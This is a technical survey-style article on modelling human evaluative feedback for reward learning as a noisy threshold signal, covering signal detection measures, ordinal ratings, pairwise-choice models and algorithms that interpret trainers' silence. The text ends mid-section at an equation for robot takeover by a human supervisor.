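# Modelling human evaluative feedback as a noisy threshold signal for reward learning

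## How a noisy threshold turns a judgement into feedback

Reward learning covers methods in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot, gets its goal from people's reactions instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. Much of it relies on evaluative feedback, in which a person judges how good the agent's behaviour was by saying "good" or "bad", giving a mark out of ten, picking the better of two attempts, or staying silent. Evaluative feedback differs from a demonstration, in which the person does the task, and from an instruction, in which the person tells the agent what to do. A trainer judges an agent's actions to teach it, while a rater scores finished outputs such as translations or chatbot answers. Usually a program then fits a function, called the reward model, to these judgements, and the agent trains to score well on it.

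The fitted reward depends on how the programmer interprets the trainer's answers. One interpretation comes from psychophysics, the study of how people's reports relate to physical stimuli. The trainer forms an impression of the behaviour's quality, with some random error, and answers according to which internal thresholds that impression passes. A "bad" can then come from bad behaviour, a strict trainer or an error in perception, and each calls for a different correction to the learned reward. Real trainers depart from this model in many ways, but it provides quantities for measuring those departures.

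### Feedback as a number

A simpler approach treats the trainer's answer as a number to be maximised. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method built on this approach. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program turns the presses into a positive or negative number h and learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts h from the situation s and the action a. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted h. In the linear version that Knox and Stone tested, every press shifts the weights in proportion to the error, h − Ĥ.

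Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up future reward, TAMER does not add up future feedback. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later consequences, so each press directly labels what the agent just did. In fast tasks, the program must still estimate which action the trainer meant. In their simulation of a car in a valley, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and the program spread each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, an interval Knox and Stone set by hand.

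Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained the car. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared a mean of about 66 lines per game, while the other published algorithms in the comparison had reached five lines or none. Some of those algorithms later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. So in 2009, treating feedback as a number already worked well enough for people to teach a simple agent quickly.

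Knox and Stone's method does not model how the trainer arrives at the feedback h. They fitted the weights of Ĥ to people's key presses, but did not fit a threshold or a noise scale. When h is zero, the program skips the update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied. The agent compares predictions only within one situation, so Ĥ can predict the wrong magnitude of feedback everywhere and still produce the right behaviour, provided that it ranks the actions as the trainer's own feedback would.

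### One threshold and some noise

Suppose now that a piece of behaviour has a latent value v, a quality that the trainer perceives only with error. The impression is x = v + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The trainer answers "good" if x exceeds a threshold θ and "bad" otherwise. The probability of praise is then

P("good" | v) = Φ((v − θ) / σ),

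where Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u. Behaviour exactly at the threshold earns praise half the time. One noise unit above it the figure is 84%, and two units above it 98%.

Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, trace the ingredients of the noisy threshold model to Thurstone's 1927 work on judgement and to the signal detection theory that Green and Swets set out in 1966. Signal detection theory describes an observer deciding whether a faint signal was present, and its term for the threshold is the criterion. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* lists the standard assumptions: the experimenter cannot observe the observer's impression x, each of the two kinds of stimulus produces a normal distribution of impressions, the two distributions have equal variance, and the criterion maps x to a response.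 Replacing "signal" with "good behaviour" gives a model of feedback.

The threshold model explains why TAMER can succeed without using it. If praise counts as +1 and punishment as −1, the average feedback on an action is 2Φ((v − θ)/σ) − 1, which rises whenever v rises. A program that learns this average ranks actions correctly without knowing θ or σ, as long as the same threshold and noise scale apply to all of them. If the threshold differs between situations, sessions or people, the ranking may be wrong. Knox and Stone conjectured, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would raise the threshold.

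The share of praise, plotted against v, forms an S-shaped curve that psychologists call the psychometric function. Changing θ shifts the curve sideways, and changing σ alters its steepness. The usual explanations for the S shape rely on noisy internal representations or on evidence that accumulates over time. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) instead derives it from the assumption that telling neighbouring values apart takes mental effort, and that the observer is only as precise as the stakes justify. Higher rewards for correct answers therefore make the curve steeper. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. If its account holds for trainers, σ depends partly on the pay and effort in a given session and cannot be a fixed trait of the person.

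Even on behaviour that is plainly excellent, people sometimes press the wrong key or look away. The fuller psychometric function allows for this. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, write it as

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x),

where F is the S-shaped curve, γ is the floor and 1 − λ the ceiling. In their usage γ is the guessing rate and λ alone the lapse rate. For "good" and "bad" answers another bookkeeping is handier. Let the lapse rate ℓ be the share of all answers that ignore the behaviour, and let g be the chance that such an answer happens to be praise. Then γ = ℓg and λ = ℓ(1 − g). A trainer who answers by coin-flip one time in ten has a curve that runs from 5% to 95%, and no behaviour, however good, earns more praise than that. Only very good and very bad behaviour reveals the floor and the ceiling,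 so a session full of borderline cases cannot distinguish lapses from ordinary noise.

Shajarisales and colleagues apply the function to experts who mark only positive examples, such as fake reviews, and leave everything else unmarked. The chance that an item is marked is the chance that it is positive multiplied by the chance that the expert spots a positive item with those features. Both chances are unknown, and an unmarked item may be negative or merely missed, so without further restrictions many pairs of functions give the same product. They resolve this by requiring the spotting function to be the smoother of the two. Silence from a human trainer raises a similar problem, which TAMER avoids by skipping silent moments, though this discards any information the silence contained.

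### Telling strictness from perception

With only two kinds of behaviour, good and bad, two numbers sum up a trainer. Measure everything in noise units, place bad actions at −d′/2 and good ones at +d′/2, and put the threshold at c. The distance d′ is the sensitivity: how far apart good and bad behaviour lie in the trainer's perception. Let H be the share of good actions that the trainer praises (hits) and FA the share of bad actions praised (false alarms). The threshold formula gives H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c). Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting and adding the two lines yields

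d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)).

A positive c means a strict trainer, whose threshold lies above the midpoint. Some papers, including *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, print the second formula without the minus sign, which reverses the sign of c and makes a strict trainer look lenient.

Two hypothetical trainers have the same d′ of 1.5. Trainer A places the threshold at the midpoint, and trainer B places it 0.75 higher.

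| | Trainer A | Trainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.75 |
| Good actions praised | 77% | 50% |
| Bad actions praised | 23% | 7% |
| Accuracy when half of the actions are good | 77% | 72% |
| Accuracy when one action in five is good | 77% | 85% |
| Average feedback on a good action (+1 or −1) | +0.55 | 0 |
| Average feedback on a bad action (+1 or −1) | −0.55 | −0.87 |

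Trainers A and B perceive actions equally well, but A looks like the better judge when good and bad actions are equally common, and B looks better when the agent is still unskilled and only one action in five is good. Accuracy depends on the trainer's strictness and the agent's current skill as well as the trainer's perception.

The last two rows show the effect of treating the answers as numbers. Each trainer's feedback, taken alone, still ranks good actions above bad ones. But A's feedback averages 0 for an action exactly halfway between good and bad, which is also B's average for a good action. A program that pools their feedback without recording who gave it therefore can't distinguish a halfway action judged by A from a good action judged by B.

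The same confusion occurs outside human feedback. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to language models that must decide whether a situation calls for an action, such as using a tool. On one benchmark, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool, even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

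A trainer who never praises a bad action has a false-alarm rate of 0, and because z(0) is minus infinity, d′ and c have no finite value. *Failure to Affect Decision Criteria During Recognition Memory* reports three such cases in its memory experiment and adds 0.5 to the numerator of the rate. For a trainer who judged only 20 bad actions, this correction changes the rate from 0% to 2.5%, and the resulting d′ depends a good deal on it.

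Lapses also lower d′. If trainer A answers one time in ten by coin flip, the praise rates move to 75% and 25%, and the formula gives a d′ of about 1.3 instead of 1.5, even though A's perception is as sharp as before on the other trials.

The assumption of equal spreads is more awkward. It implies that plotting z(H) against z(FA) for one person at several levels of strictness gives a line with slope 1. Benjamin and colleagues report that the slope is often about 0.8 in tests of recognition memory and about 0.6 for the detection of brain tumours. The traditional explanation is that impressions of the "signal" items vary more than impressions of the rest. Good behaviour could easily vary more than bad behaviour too, or less. Suppose that its spread is 1.25 times that of bad behaviour and its mean is 1.5 units higher. A trainer with a threshold halfway between the means then gets a measured d′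 of 1.35, and one with a threshold at the mean of good behaviour gets 1.5. The stricter trainer seems more perceptive, but the difference is an artefact of assuming equal spreads. It cannot be detected from a single pair of rates, because one point does not determine a slope.

### Several thresholds

Ratings supply more points. To produce K ordered answers the model needs K − 1 thresholds, which cut the latent scale into intervals. The probability of an answer is the share of the noise distribution that falls into its interval:

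P(answer k | v) = Φ((θₖ − v) / σ) − Φ((θₖ₋₁ − v) / σ),

with the outermost thresholds at minus and plus infinity. Statisticians know the fitted version as ordinal regression.

Suppose a scale of "bad", "poor", "fair" and "good" has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the noise scale is 0.5, and the behaviour has a latent value of 0.3. The thresholds then lie −2.6, −0.6 and 1.4 noise units from the value. The standard normal distribution has 0.5%, 27.4% and 91.9% of its mass below those points. The differences between successive percentages give the probability of each answer, which is about 0.5% for "bad", 27% for "poor", 64% for "fair" and 8% for "good". It is therefore unsurprising if a trainer who sees the same clip twice answers "poor" once and "fair" once.

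The number reading codes the four answers as 1 to 4 and averages them, which distorts the distances between behaviours. At latent values of 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8, the expected ratings are 2.80, 3.29, 3.72 and 3.95. The behaviour improves by the same amount at each step, but the rating rises less than half as much at the last step as at the first, because it cannot exceed 4. This does no harm to a TAMER agent choosing one action at a time, since the order of the actions is preserved. It matters for an agent that adds up rewards over time or weighs a safe option against a gamble, because those calculations depend on the sizes of the rewards.

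Finer scales also make more work for the person. Benjamin and colleagues fitted five thresholds to each person's answers on a six-point confidence scale, and they argue that keeping several thresholds in mind burdens memory and so adds error. In support they cite a 2008 experiment by Benjamin, Lee and Diaz, in which people told studied from unstudied words best when they answered yes or no, less well on a four-point scale and worst on an eight-point scale. The experiment tested memory for words, so it is an open question whether a ten-point scale would burden a robot's trainer as much, but a designer should not assume that extra categories add no work.

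### Comparing two behaviours

Comparisons avoid the threshold altogether. If a person perceives two behaviours a and b with independent normal errors and picks the one that seems better, then

P(a over b) = Φ((v_a − v_b) / (σ√2)).

The √2 appears because two errors enter, and θ has dropped out: a strict person and a lenient one who see the same values with the same noise give the same answers. Machine learning mostly uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one,

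P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_a − v_b))) = exp(βv_a) / (exp(βv_a) + exp(βv_b)).

The logistic model of pairwise choice is called the Bradley-Terry model in statistics. In reinforcement learning it is usually called Boltzmann choice or "Boltzmann rationality", after a physics formula of the same form. Its parameter β is an inverse noise scale. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the better behaviour more reliably. Assuming normal instead of logistic noise hardly changes the fit, because a logistic curve with β = 1.7 stays within about one percentage point of the standard normal cumulative curve everywhere. If the questionnaire allows the answer "about equal", the person gives it when the perceived difference falls inside an indifference interval around zero, and the ends of that interval act as thresholds.

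The "rationality" parameter β measures only how steeply choices follow value differences, not a trait of character. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reanalyses 31,854 choices by 25 participants, who had to say which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target orientation. The slopes fitted to each participant differ by a factor of six. On a logistic curve, when the participant with the flattest slope is right 60% of the time, the one with the steepest is right 92% of the time. The task was visual and had a correct answer, so the factor of six does not carry over to opinions about robots or chatbots, though people seem unlikely to agree more there. The slope also combines the effects of attention, effort and acuity, which cannot be separated using choices alone. A single choice does not show whether the two options were nearly tied or clearly different but poorly inspected. Response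 times in the same data did carry that information, and the paper recommends recording them.

Using a single β for everyone is still a common simplification. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that people's errors are more than random noise around a shared truth, and that models of feedback should vary with the person, the context and the moment. Their position paper lists research questions but reports no measurements. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026) address the questions about differences between people in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. They treat each crowd worker's competence as a parameter in the Boltzmann model and learn it jointly with the rewards from pairwise comparisons.

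### What the answers cannot separate

Fitting such a model gives numbers for the values, thresholds and noise, but some of these are set by convention because the latent scale has no natural origin or unit. In the four-category example, adding 5 to the latent value and to each threshold leaves the percentages unchanged. So does doubling the value, the thresholds and the noise. The analyst must therefore fix an origin and a unit before fitting the model. Signal detection theory sets the standard deviation of the noise to 1, which *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* describes as essentially an arbitrary choice. Reward models based on comparisons often set β to 1.

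A trainer with a d′ of 3 may have half the noise of a trainer with a d′ of 1.5, or may see the behaviours as twice as far apart. If both judge the same clips, and we assume the clips have the same latent values for both, the data determine the ratio of their noise scales and the distance between their thresholds. If that assumption fails, a difference in taste looks like a difference in strictness or care. Comparisons are even less informative in one respect, because they contain no origin, so a person who prefers a to b may think both are terrible.

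The quantity an experimenter controls may also differ from the one that decides a person's answer. For example, an experimenter may order robot clips by distance from the goal while the trainer judges smoothness of motion. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* calls this the problem of indeterminate mapping, because in most signal detection tasks nobody knows how the observer turns the first quantity into the second. Testing whether a criterion stays fixed therefore requires a task in which one can plausibly treat the two quantities as the same, and in which people have a reason to move the criterion.

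Dong and colleagues addressed the same problem for language models by constructing the scale themselves. Their questions describe an object's state and a tool, a rule computes how much closer the tool brings the object to its goal, and the boundary between a warranted "yes" and "no" lies at zero for every model. They then fitted a logistic curve whose slope is the sensitivity and whose crossing point at one half is the criterion. Two of their findings should concern anyone who fits such curves to people. A plain step at zero predicted held-out answers as well as the smooth curve did, and in 9 of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion the rate of "yes" never reached one half, so the crossing point came from the fitted curve and not from the data. They also found that the criterion absorbs every bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. To distinguish such a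 preference from a real threshold on the evidence, they asked the question in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"). After recoding, a real threshold stays the same, while a preference for the word "no" changes sign. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". Feedback from a human trainer who prefers one button would need the same check.

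The hardest case is a threshold that wobbles. Let θ vary at random from one answer to the next with standard deviation σ_θ, independently of the perceptual noise. The two variances add, and the probability of praise becomes

P("good" | v) = Φ((v − θ̄) / √(σ² + σ_θ²)),

where θ̄ is the average threshold. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a sharp-eyed trainer with unsteady standards from a steady one with poor eyesight. If trainer A's threshold wobbled by one noise unit, the measured d′ would fall from 1.5 to about 1.06. Benjamin and colleagues state the consequence for memory research plainly: theory alone cannot divide the total into its parts, and only an experiment that changes one of them can.

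Benjamin and colleagues separated perceptual noise from threshold noise by testing groups of words. Nineteen students studied a list and then judged sets of one, two or four words, in which either all of the words or none had been on the list. If people average their impressions over a set, the perceptual variance is divided by the number of words. The threshold variance should not shrink, because the threshold applies once per set. With perceptual noise alone, sensitivity should double from the measured 0.64 for one word to 1.28 for four, but it rose only to 1.10. After fitting several models to each student's ratings, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the threshold noise was substantial. This inference depends on the averaging assumption, because if people judged each word against a fresh threshold, the two variances could not be separated.

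Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012) challenged this conclusion in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysing the data and adding an experiment of their own. *Where is the criterion noise in recognition? (Almost) everyplace you look* was a reply to their paper. Specialists who designed experiments to find criterion noise thus disagree about how large it is in memory tasks, and ordinary feedback data, which was not collected for this purpose, will not settle the question for trainers.

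Cabrera, Lu and Dosher (2015), in *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*, extended signal detection theory to estimate decision noise and encoding noise separately. *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making* relies on the fact that a choice between two displays needs hardly any threshold. People judged whether a number of dots came from a high or a low distribution, and in a separate task they picked the square with more dots. The noise in the second task sets an upper bound on the sensory part of the noise in the first. Reward learning studies could use the same method with little extra work by having the same people rate some clips and compare others. If the ratings are noisier than the comparisons can account for, unsteady thresholds are a plausible cause.

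When the threshold drifts slowly instead of changing independently at every answer, the order of the answers contains information about its path. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) simulated observers whose threshold, or criterion, on each trial depended partly on its previous position. An analysis that assumed a fixed threshold underestimated both d′ and the slope of the psychometric function. It also found a tendency to repeat the previous answer that the simulated observers did not have, because a threshold that stays low or high for a while produces runs of the same answer. Their model estimates the threshold's path and the speed and size of its fluctuations, pooling data across people. In their tests it recovered the path from as few as 500 answers per person, whereas an earlier method had been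 tried only on simulated sets of 40,000 trials and on 50,000 trials from rats. The model needs to know who gave each answer and where it came in the sequence, so it cannot be applied to a feedback data set that keeps only the average rating of each clip.

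## Praise, punishment and silence from trainers of simulated agents

A trainer with one key for "good" and one for "bad" can also press neither. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge the moves of a Pac-Man player, and on average the volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time. TAMER skips such moments, and some other programs record them as a reward of zero. But silence can also be feedback, as when someone who trains a dog with treats and never scolds it withholds a treat.

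### A habit of withholding

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which models the trainer's feedback in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the agent took the right action, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then withholds praise with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right, or withholds punishment with probability μ₋ if it seemed wrong. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives the chance of each response.

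| | Praise | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ |
| Wrong action | ε(1 − μ₊) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

For each situation, the program stores the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants. After a response, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that response if the action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The agent always takes the action most likely to be the right one.

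Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent has four possible actions, each starting at 25%. Praise raises the chosen action to 75% whatever the trainer's habits, because the factor 1 − μ₊ appears in both rows and cancels. Punishment lowers it to just under 4%. The effect of silence depends on the two withholding rates, and there is no effect if they are equal. If the trainer withholds praise 10% of the time and punishment 90% of the time, silence lowers the action to 7%, almost as far as a punishment would. If those rates are swapped, silence raises it to 60%.

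The error rate ε is a crude model of perceptual noise. Actions are either right or wrong, with no latent values in between, so the trainer is as likely to approve of a serious mistake as of a near miss.

SABL needs ε, μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, and Loftin and colleagues set them by hand. Their second program, I-SABL, keeps ε fixed but infers the two withholding rates during training. It begins with all combinations equally likely. Once explicit feedback has settled the right action in a few situations, the record shows which kind of action this trainer passes over in silence, and the program can then interpret silence in the remaining situations. The calculation alternates between weighing the possible habits, given the current guess at the right actions, and choosing the right actions again, given those weights. For each situation it comes down to picking the action with the highest score

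α × (praises − punishments) + β × (silences).

The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. β is the average log ratio of the two entries in the silence column, taken over the plausible habits. It is negative for a trainer who mostly withholds punishment and positive for one who mostly withholds praise.

### What the trainers of a virtual dog did

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), the longer journal version, gives the fullest account of the studies with people. Participants trained a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran in one of four directions. Loftin and colleagues recruited volunteers at a university and in dog-training communities. In the first study, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog.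 In the second, 43 took part and 26 finished training at least one.

To classify a training session, Loftin and colleagues counted how often the trainer responded to right actions and to wrong ones. These counts are estimates of μ₊ and μ₋ from real trainers. In 125 of the 227 sessions the trainer was "reward-focused", responding to most right actions and ignoring most wrong ones. Another 93 sessions were "balanced", with responses to most actions of both kinds. Only 6 were "punishment-focused" and 3 "inactive". (The shorter paper labels the same counts as participants, but only 169 people took part, so they must be sessions.)

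Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk behaved differently from the volunteers. Across three studies with the same task, Loftin and colleagues excluded sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task. Of the remaining 519 sessions, 86% were balanced and 11% were reward-focused. Recruitment explains part of the difference, since the volunteer studies had sought out dog trainers, and in the first of them people with more dog-training experience were more often reward-focused. Drawing the agent as a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 14% and 10% in the two silent conditions. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such conditions influenced the trainers, but their significance tests do not support this.

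The estimated error rate was 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Both figures are rough, because only explicit responses can reveal an error, and which responses are explicit depends on the trainer's habits. For example, if a trainer with a true error rate ε of 5% withholds punishment 90% of the time and praise 10% of the time, almost a third of the trainer's explicit responses to wrong actions are mistaken praise.

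In the first study, 53% of the sessions with SABL ended with a fully correct agent, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as numbers. One of these skipped silent episodes, as TAMER does, and the other counted them as zero. SABL also reached the fully correct policy in fewer steps. SABL's advantage cannot come from interpreting silence, because Loftin and colleagues set the two withholding rates equal, which makes SABL ignore silence. It may come from SABL using only the last key press for each action, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other two programs added up all the presses.

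The second study does isolate the value of silence. I-SABL produced a fully correct agent in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which ignores silence, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to do so. The two did not differ significantly in the time they took to learn the first half or three quarters of the task, as one would expect if I-SABL must first infer the trainer's habits. The test favoured I-SABL, however, because most participants had trained dogs and about three quarters of the sessions started out reward-focused. Silence would have added less information with the Mechanical Turk workers, who seldom left a wrong action unpunished.

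### The price of misreading silence

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to measure how much a wrong assumption slows learning. The agent moved on a 15-by-15 grid and had to find out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. The researchers set all the parameters by hand, with an error rate of 5% and withholding rates of 10% or 90%. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy.

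| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL set to balanced | SABL set to reward-focused | SABL set to punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

The 95% confidence intervals range from about ±9 to ±28 steps, so the smaller differences mean little. Ignoring silence more than doubles the training time when the trainer is not balanced. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer means is far worse. A reward-focused trainer stays silent after most wrong actions, and if the program treats that silence as approval, the agent repeats the mistakes. Inferring the trainer's habit adds little training time by comparison, even when the trainer is balanced and inference cannot help.

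These simulated trainers followed exactly the model the programs were built on, and they kept to one habit throughout. Trainers in most real sessions of the first volunteer study also kept to one habit, but in about 7% of sessions the trainer began reward-focused and ended balanced. One participant described rewarding early successes generously and adding punishments only once the dog "had 'learned'" the task. With such a trainer, the meaning of silence changes partway through the session, whether it follows a mistake or a success.

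### Feedback that depends on the distance from the best action

Some tasks have no sharp line between right and wrong. If someone likes the lamp at 55% brightness, 66% may also earn a "good". He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, therefore let the chances of praise and punishment vary with the distance d between the agent's action and the one the trainer prefers. They define a closeness

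q = exp(−d² / 2w²),

which is 1 at the preferred action and falls towards 0 further away. The width w sets how fast it falls. The chances of the three responses are then

P(praise) = M₊ q

P(punishment) = M₋ (1 − 0.99 q)

P(silence) = 1 − P(praise) − P(punishment).

M₊ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, and M₋ the chance of punishment for a very distant one. The 0.99 leaves a small chance that the trainer punishes even the preferred action. (He and colleagues write σ for the width and μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the two maxima. Their σ is not the noise scale of the threshold model, and their μ⁺ is a chance of giving praise, whereas in SABL μ₊ is a chance of withholding it.)

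Their program, ABLUF, averages over all possible values of M₊ and M₋, as I-SABL does with the withholding rates, while it searches for the preferred action in each situation. It learns w separately. Dividing the praise rate of an action by that of the apparent best action cancels M₊, and the ratio should equal q. If the best action earns praise 90% of the time and its neighbour 50%, the ratio is 0.56 and w is about 0.92. The program makes the same comparison for punishments and adjusts w by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the squared mismatch over all actions. A large fitted w may still mean either that the trainer is tolerant or that the trainer cannot tell neighbouring actions apart.

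He and colleagues ran two experiments with 40 people each. In the first, participants again trained a virtual dog to catch rats. This time the dog chose among six positions on each of four edges, and the rat's position varied at random. ABLUF needed fewer steps than either I-SABL or a standard method that treats feedback as numbers, and it ended closer to the best policy. In the second, students taught a real lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed an average of 6.0 steps per situation, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 14.7 for the numerical method. Students who set the brightness themselves took 7.9 steps because they went back and forth between similar levels.

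Faster learning does not show that the formula describes people's answers, because ABLUF has another advantage in both tasks. Its actions lie on a line, so praise for one brightness level also counts in favour of its neighbours, whereas I-SABL treats the ten levels as unrelated. He and colleagues did not compare the predicted and observed rates of silence, and they report how well the program recovered w only for simulated trainers. With a true width of 1, its estimates were mostly close, except in the smallest task, where it found the right actions before it had collected much feedback, and in the nine-action task, where 15 steps per situation were too few. Fixing w at a wrong value made learning worse, while fixing it at the true value worked at least as well as learning it.

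He and colleagues also simulated trainers who violate the model. Each action had random probabilities of praise, punishment and silence, except that the best action was the most likely to earn praise and the least likely to earn punishment. ABLUF still beat both rivals. An action's closeness to the best one did not help predict its feedback here, so the ordering of the actions cannot fully explain ABLUF's lead. They call this the worst case, but a trainer who praises another action more often than the one they prefer would be a harder test, because the simulated trainers' feedback still contains exactly what a learner needs to find the best action.

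### A silent zone between two thresholds

The threshold model explains silence without assuming that trainers habitually withhold feedback. It treats punishment, silence and praise as three ordered responses, with a threshold θ₊ for praise and a lower threshold θ₋ for punishment. When a trainer's impression of a behaviour falls between the two, the behaviour seems too ordinary to mention and the trainer stays silent. This silent zone is analogous to the indifference interval in comparisons of two behaviours.

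When actions are only right or wrong, the two accounts are almost impossible to tell apart. In the grid simulation, a reward-focused trainer has a 5% error rate and withholds 10% of praise and 90% of punishment. This trainer praises 85.5% of right actions and 4.5% of wrong ones, and punishes 9.5% of wrong ones. A threshold trainer gives the same three percentages if right actions lie 2.75 noise units above wrong ones, θ₊ lies 1.06 units below the right actions, and θ₋ lies 1.31 units below the wrong ones. The models differ only in how often the trainer punishes a right action, which is 0.5% of the time for the reward-focused trainer and practically never for the threshold trainer. No ordinary training session is long enough to show this difference. The "reward-focused" sessions may therefore come from people who choose to withhold punishment, or from people who punish freely but think that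 few of the dog's mistakes deserve it.

The fixed-withholding and threshold accounts predict different feedback when actions vary in quality. Under a fixed withholding rate of 90%, even a disastrous action is punished at most 10% of the time. A threshold trainer punishes an action about 90% of the time if it lies 2.6 noise units below the ordinary wrong ones. With fixed withholding, the rate of silence always lies between μ₊ and μ₋ and changes in only one direction as actions get worse. With two thresholds, it peaks for mediocre actions and approaches zero for very good and very bad ones.

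He and colleagues suggest that silence can mean "not bad" but not good either. Their formula cannot produce a peak in the middle, however. Substituting the first two chances into the third gives

P(silence) = 1 − M₋ − (M₊ − 0.99 M₋) q,

which changes in one direction only as q falls. The table compares it, for M₊ = 0.9, M₋ = 0.6 and w = 1, with a hypothetical threshold trainer for whom each step away from the best action lowers the latent value by 1. This trainer's thresholds lie 1 and 2 units below the best action, and the noise scale is 0.5.

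| Steps from the best action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance formula: praise | 90% | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| Distance formula: silence | 9% | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Distance formula: punishment | 1% | 24% | 52% | 59% |
| Two thresholds: praise | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Two thresholds: silence | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |
| Two thresholds: punishment | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% |

In both models, praise becomes less common and punishment more common as actions get worse, so a learner that looks only at explicit feedback would do well with either. An experimenter could test which model fits people by showing each trainer the same graded set of actions several times and plotting the rate of silence against quality. The experimenter could also ask after some of the silences, "If you had to choose, was that good or bad?" A trainer who withholds feedback at random, and equally often for praise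 and punishment, should answer as accurately as usual, while a trainer with a silent zone should find the question hard because they stay silent on borderline actions.

### Telling trainers what silence means

Cederborg and colleagues tried to control the meaning of silence through their instructions. Their volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The instructions for the first round didn't mention silence. In the second round, the volunteers watched mirror images of the same recordings, which made them look new. Half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and that they should press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when sure that it had taken the best action. The other half were told that silence would mean it could have done better, and that they should press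 "correct" for anything reasonably good and "bad" only for a serious mistake.

The first instruction raises both thresholds, θ₊ and θ₋, and the second lowers both. The experiment therefore changed both how strict the trainers were and what their silence meant.

An agent then learned the game from its score, and the judgements influenced which moves it chose. Cederborg and colleagues set the assumed accuracy of each judgement by hand, at 70%. They measured the quality of the judgements by the agent's average score over 1,000 games of learning.

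| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, silence not mentioned | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant "good" made their judgements less useful. Practice or fatigue cannot explain the gap between the last two rows, because both groups received their special instruction in the second round. The simulated teacher did worse than people because it marked any move that differed from its own policy as bad, including moves that also won. This is evidence against treating one action as right and all others as wrong, as SABL does.

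Cederborg and colleagues then changed how the program interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" improved learning, even with judgements from people who had been told that it meant "bad". However, the agent also learned better when the researchers marked every recorded move as good, without consulting anyone, than when they marked every move as bad. The recorded player was much better than a random one, so approving every move was useful advice in itself. A recording of a poor player might give the opposite result. The agent's score therefore shows which interpretation of silence helps on a given set of recordings, but it doesn't establish whether the trainers meant approval by it.

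### When silence means "carry on"

Later researchers took up the same problem for robots whose supervisor can stop them or take over the controls. The supervisor gives no praise here, so silence covers everything that is good enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, describe the decision with an explicit threshold:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q_human − Q_robot − c).

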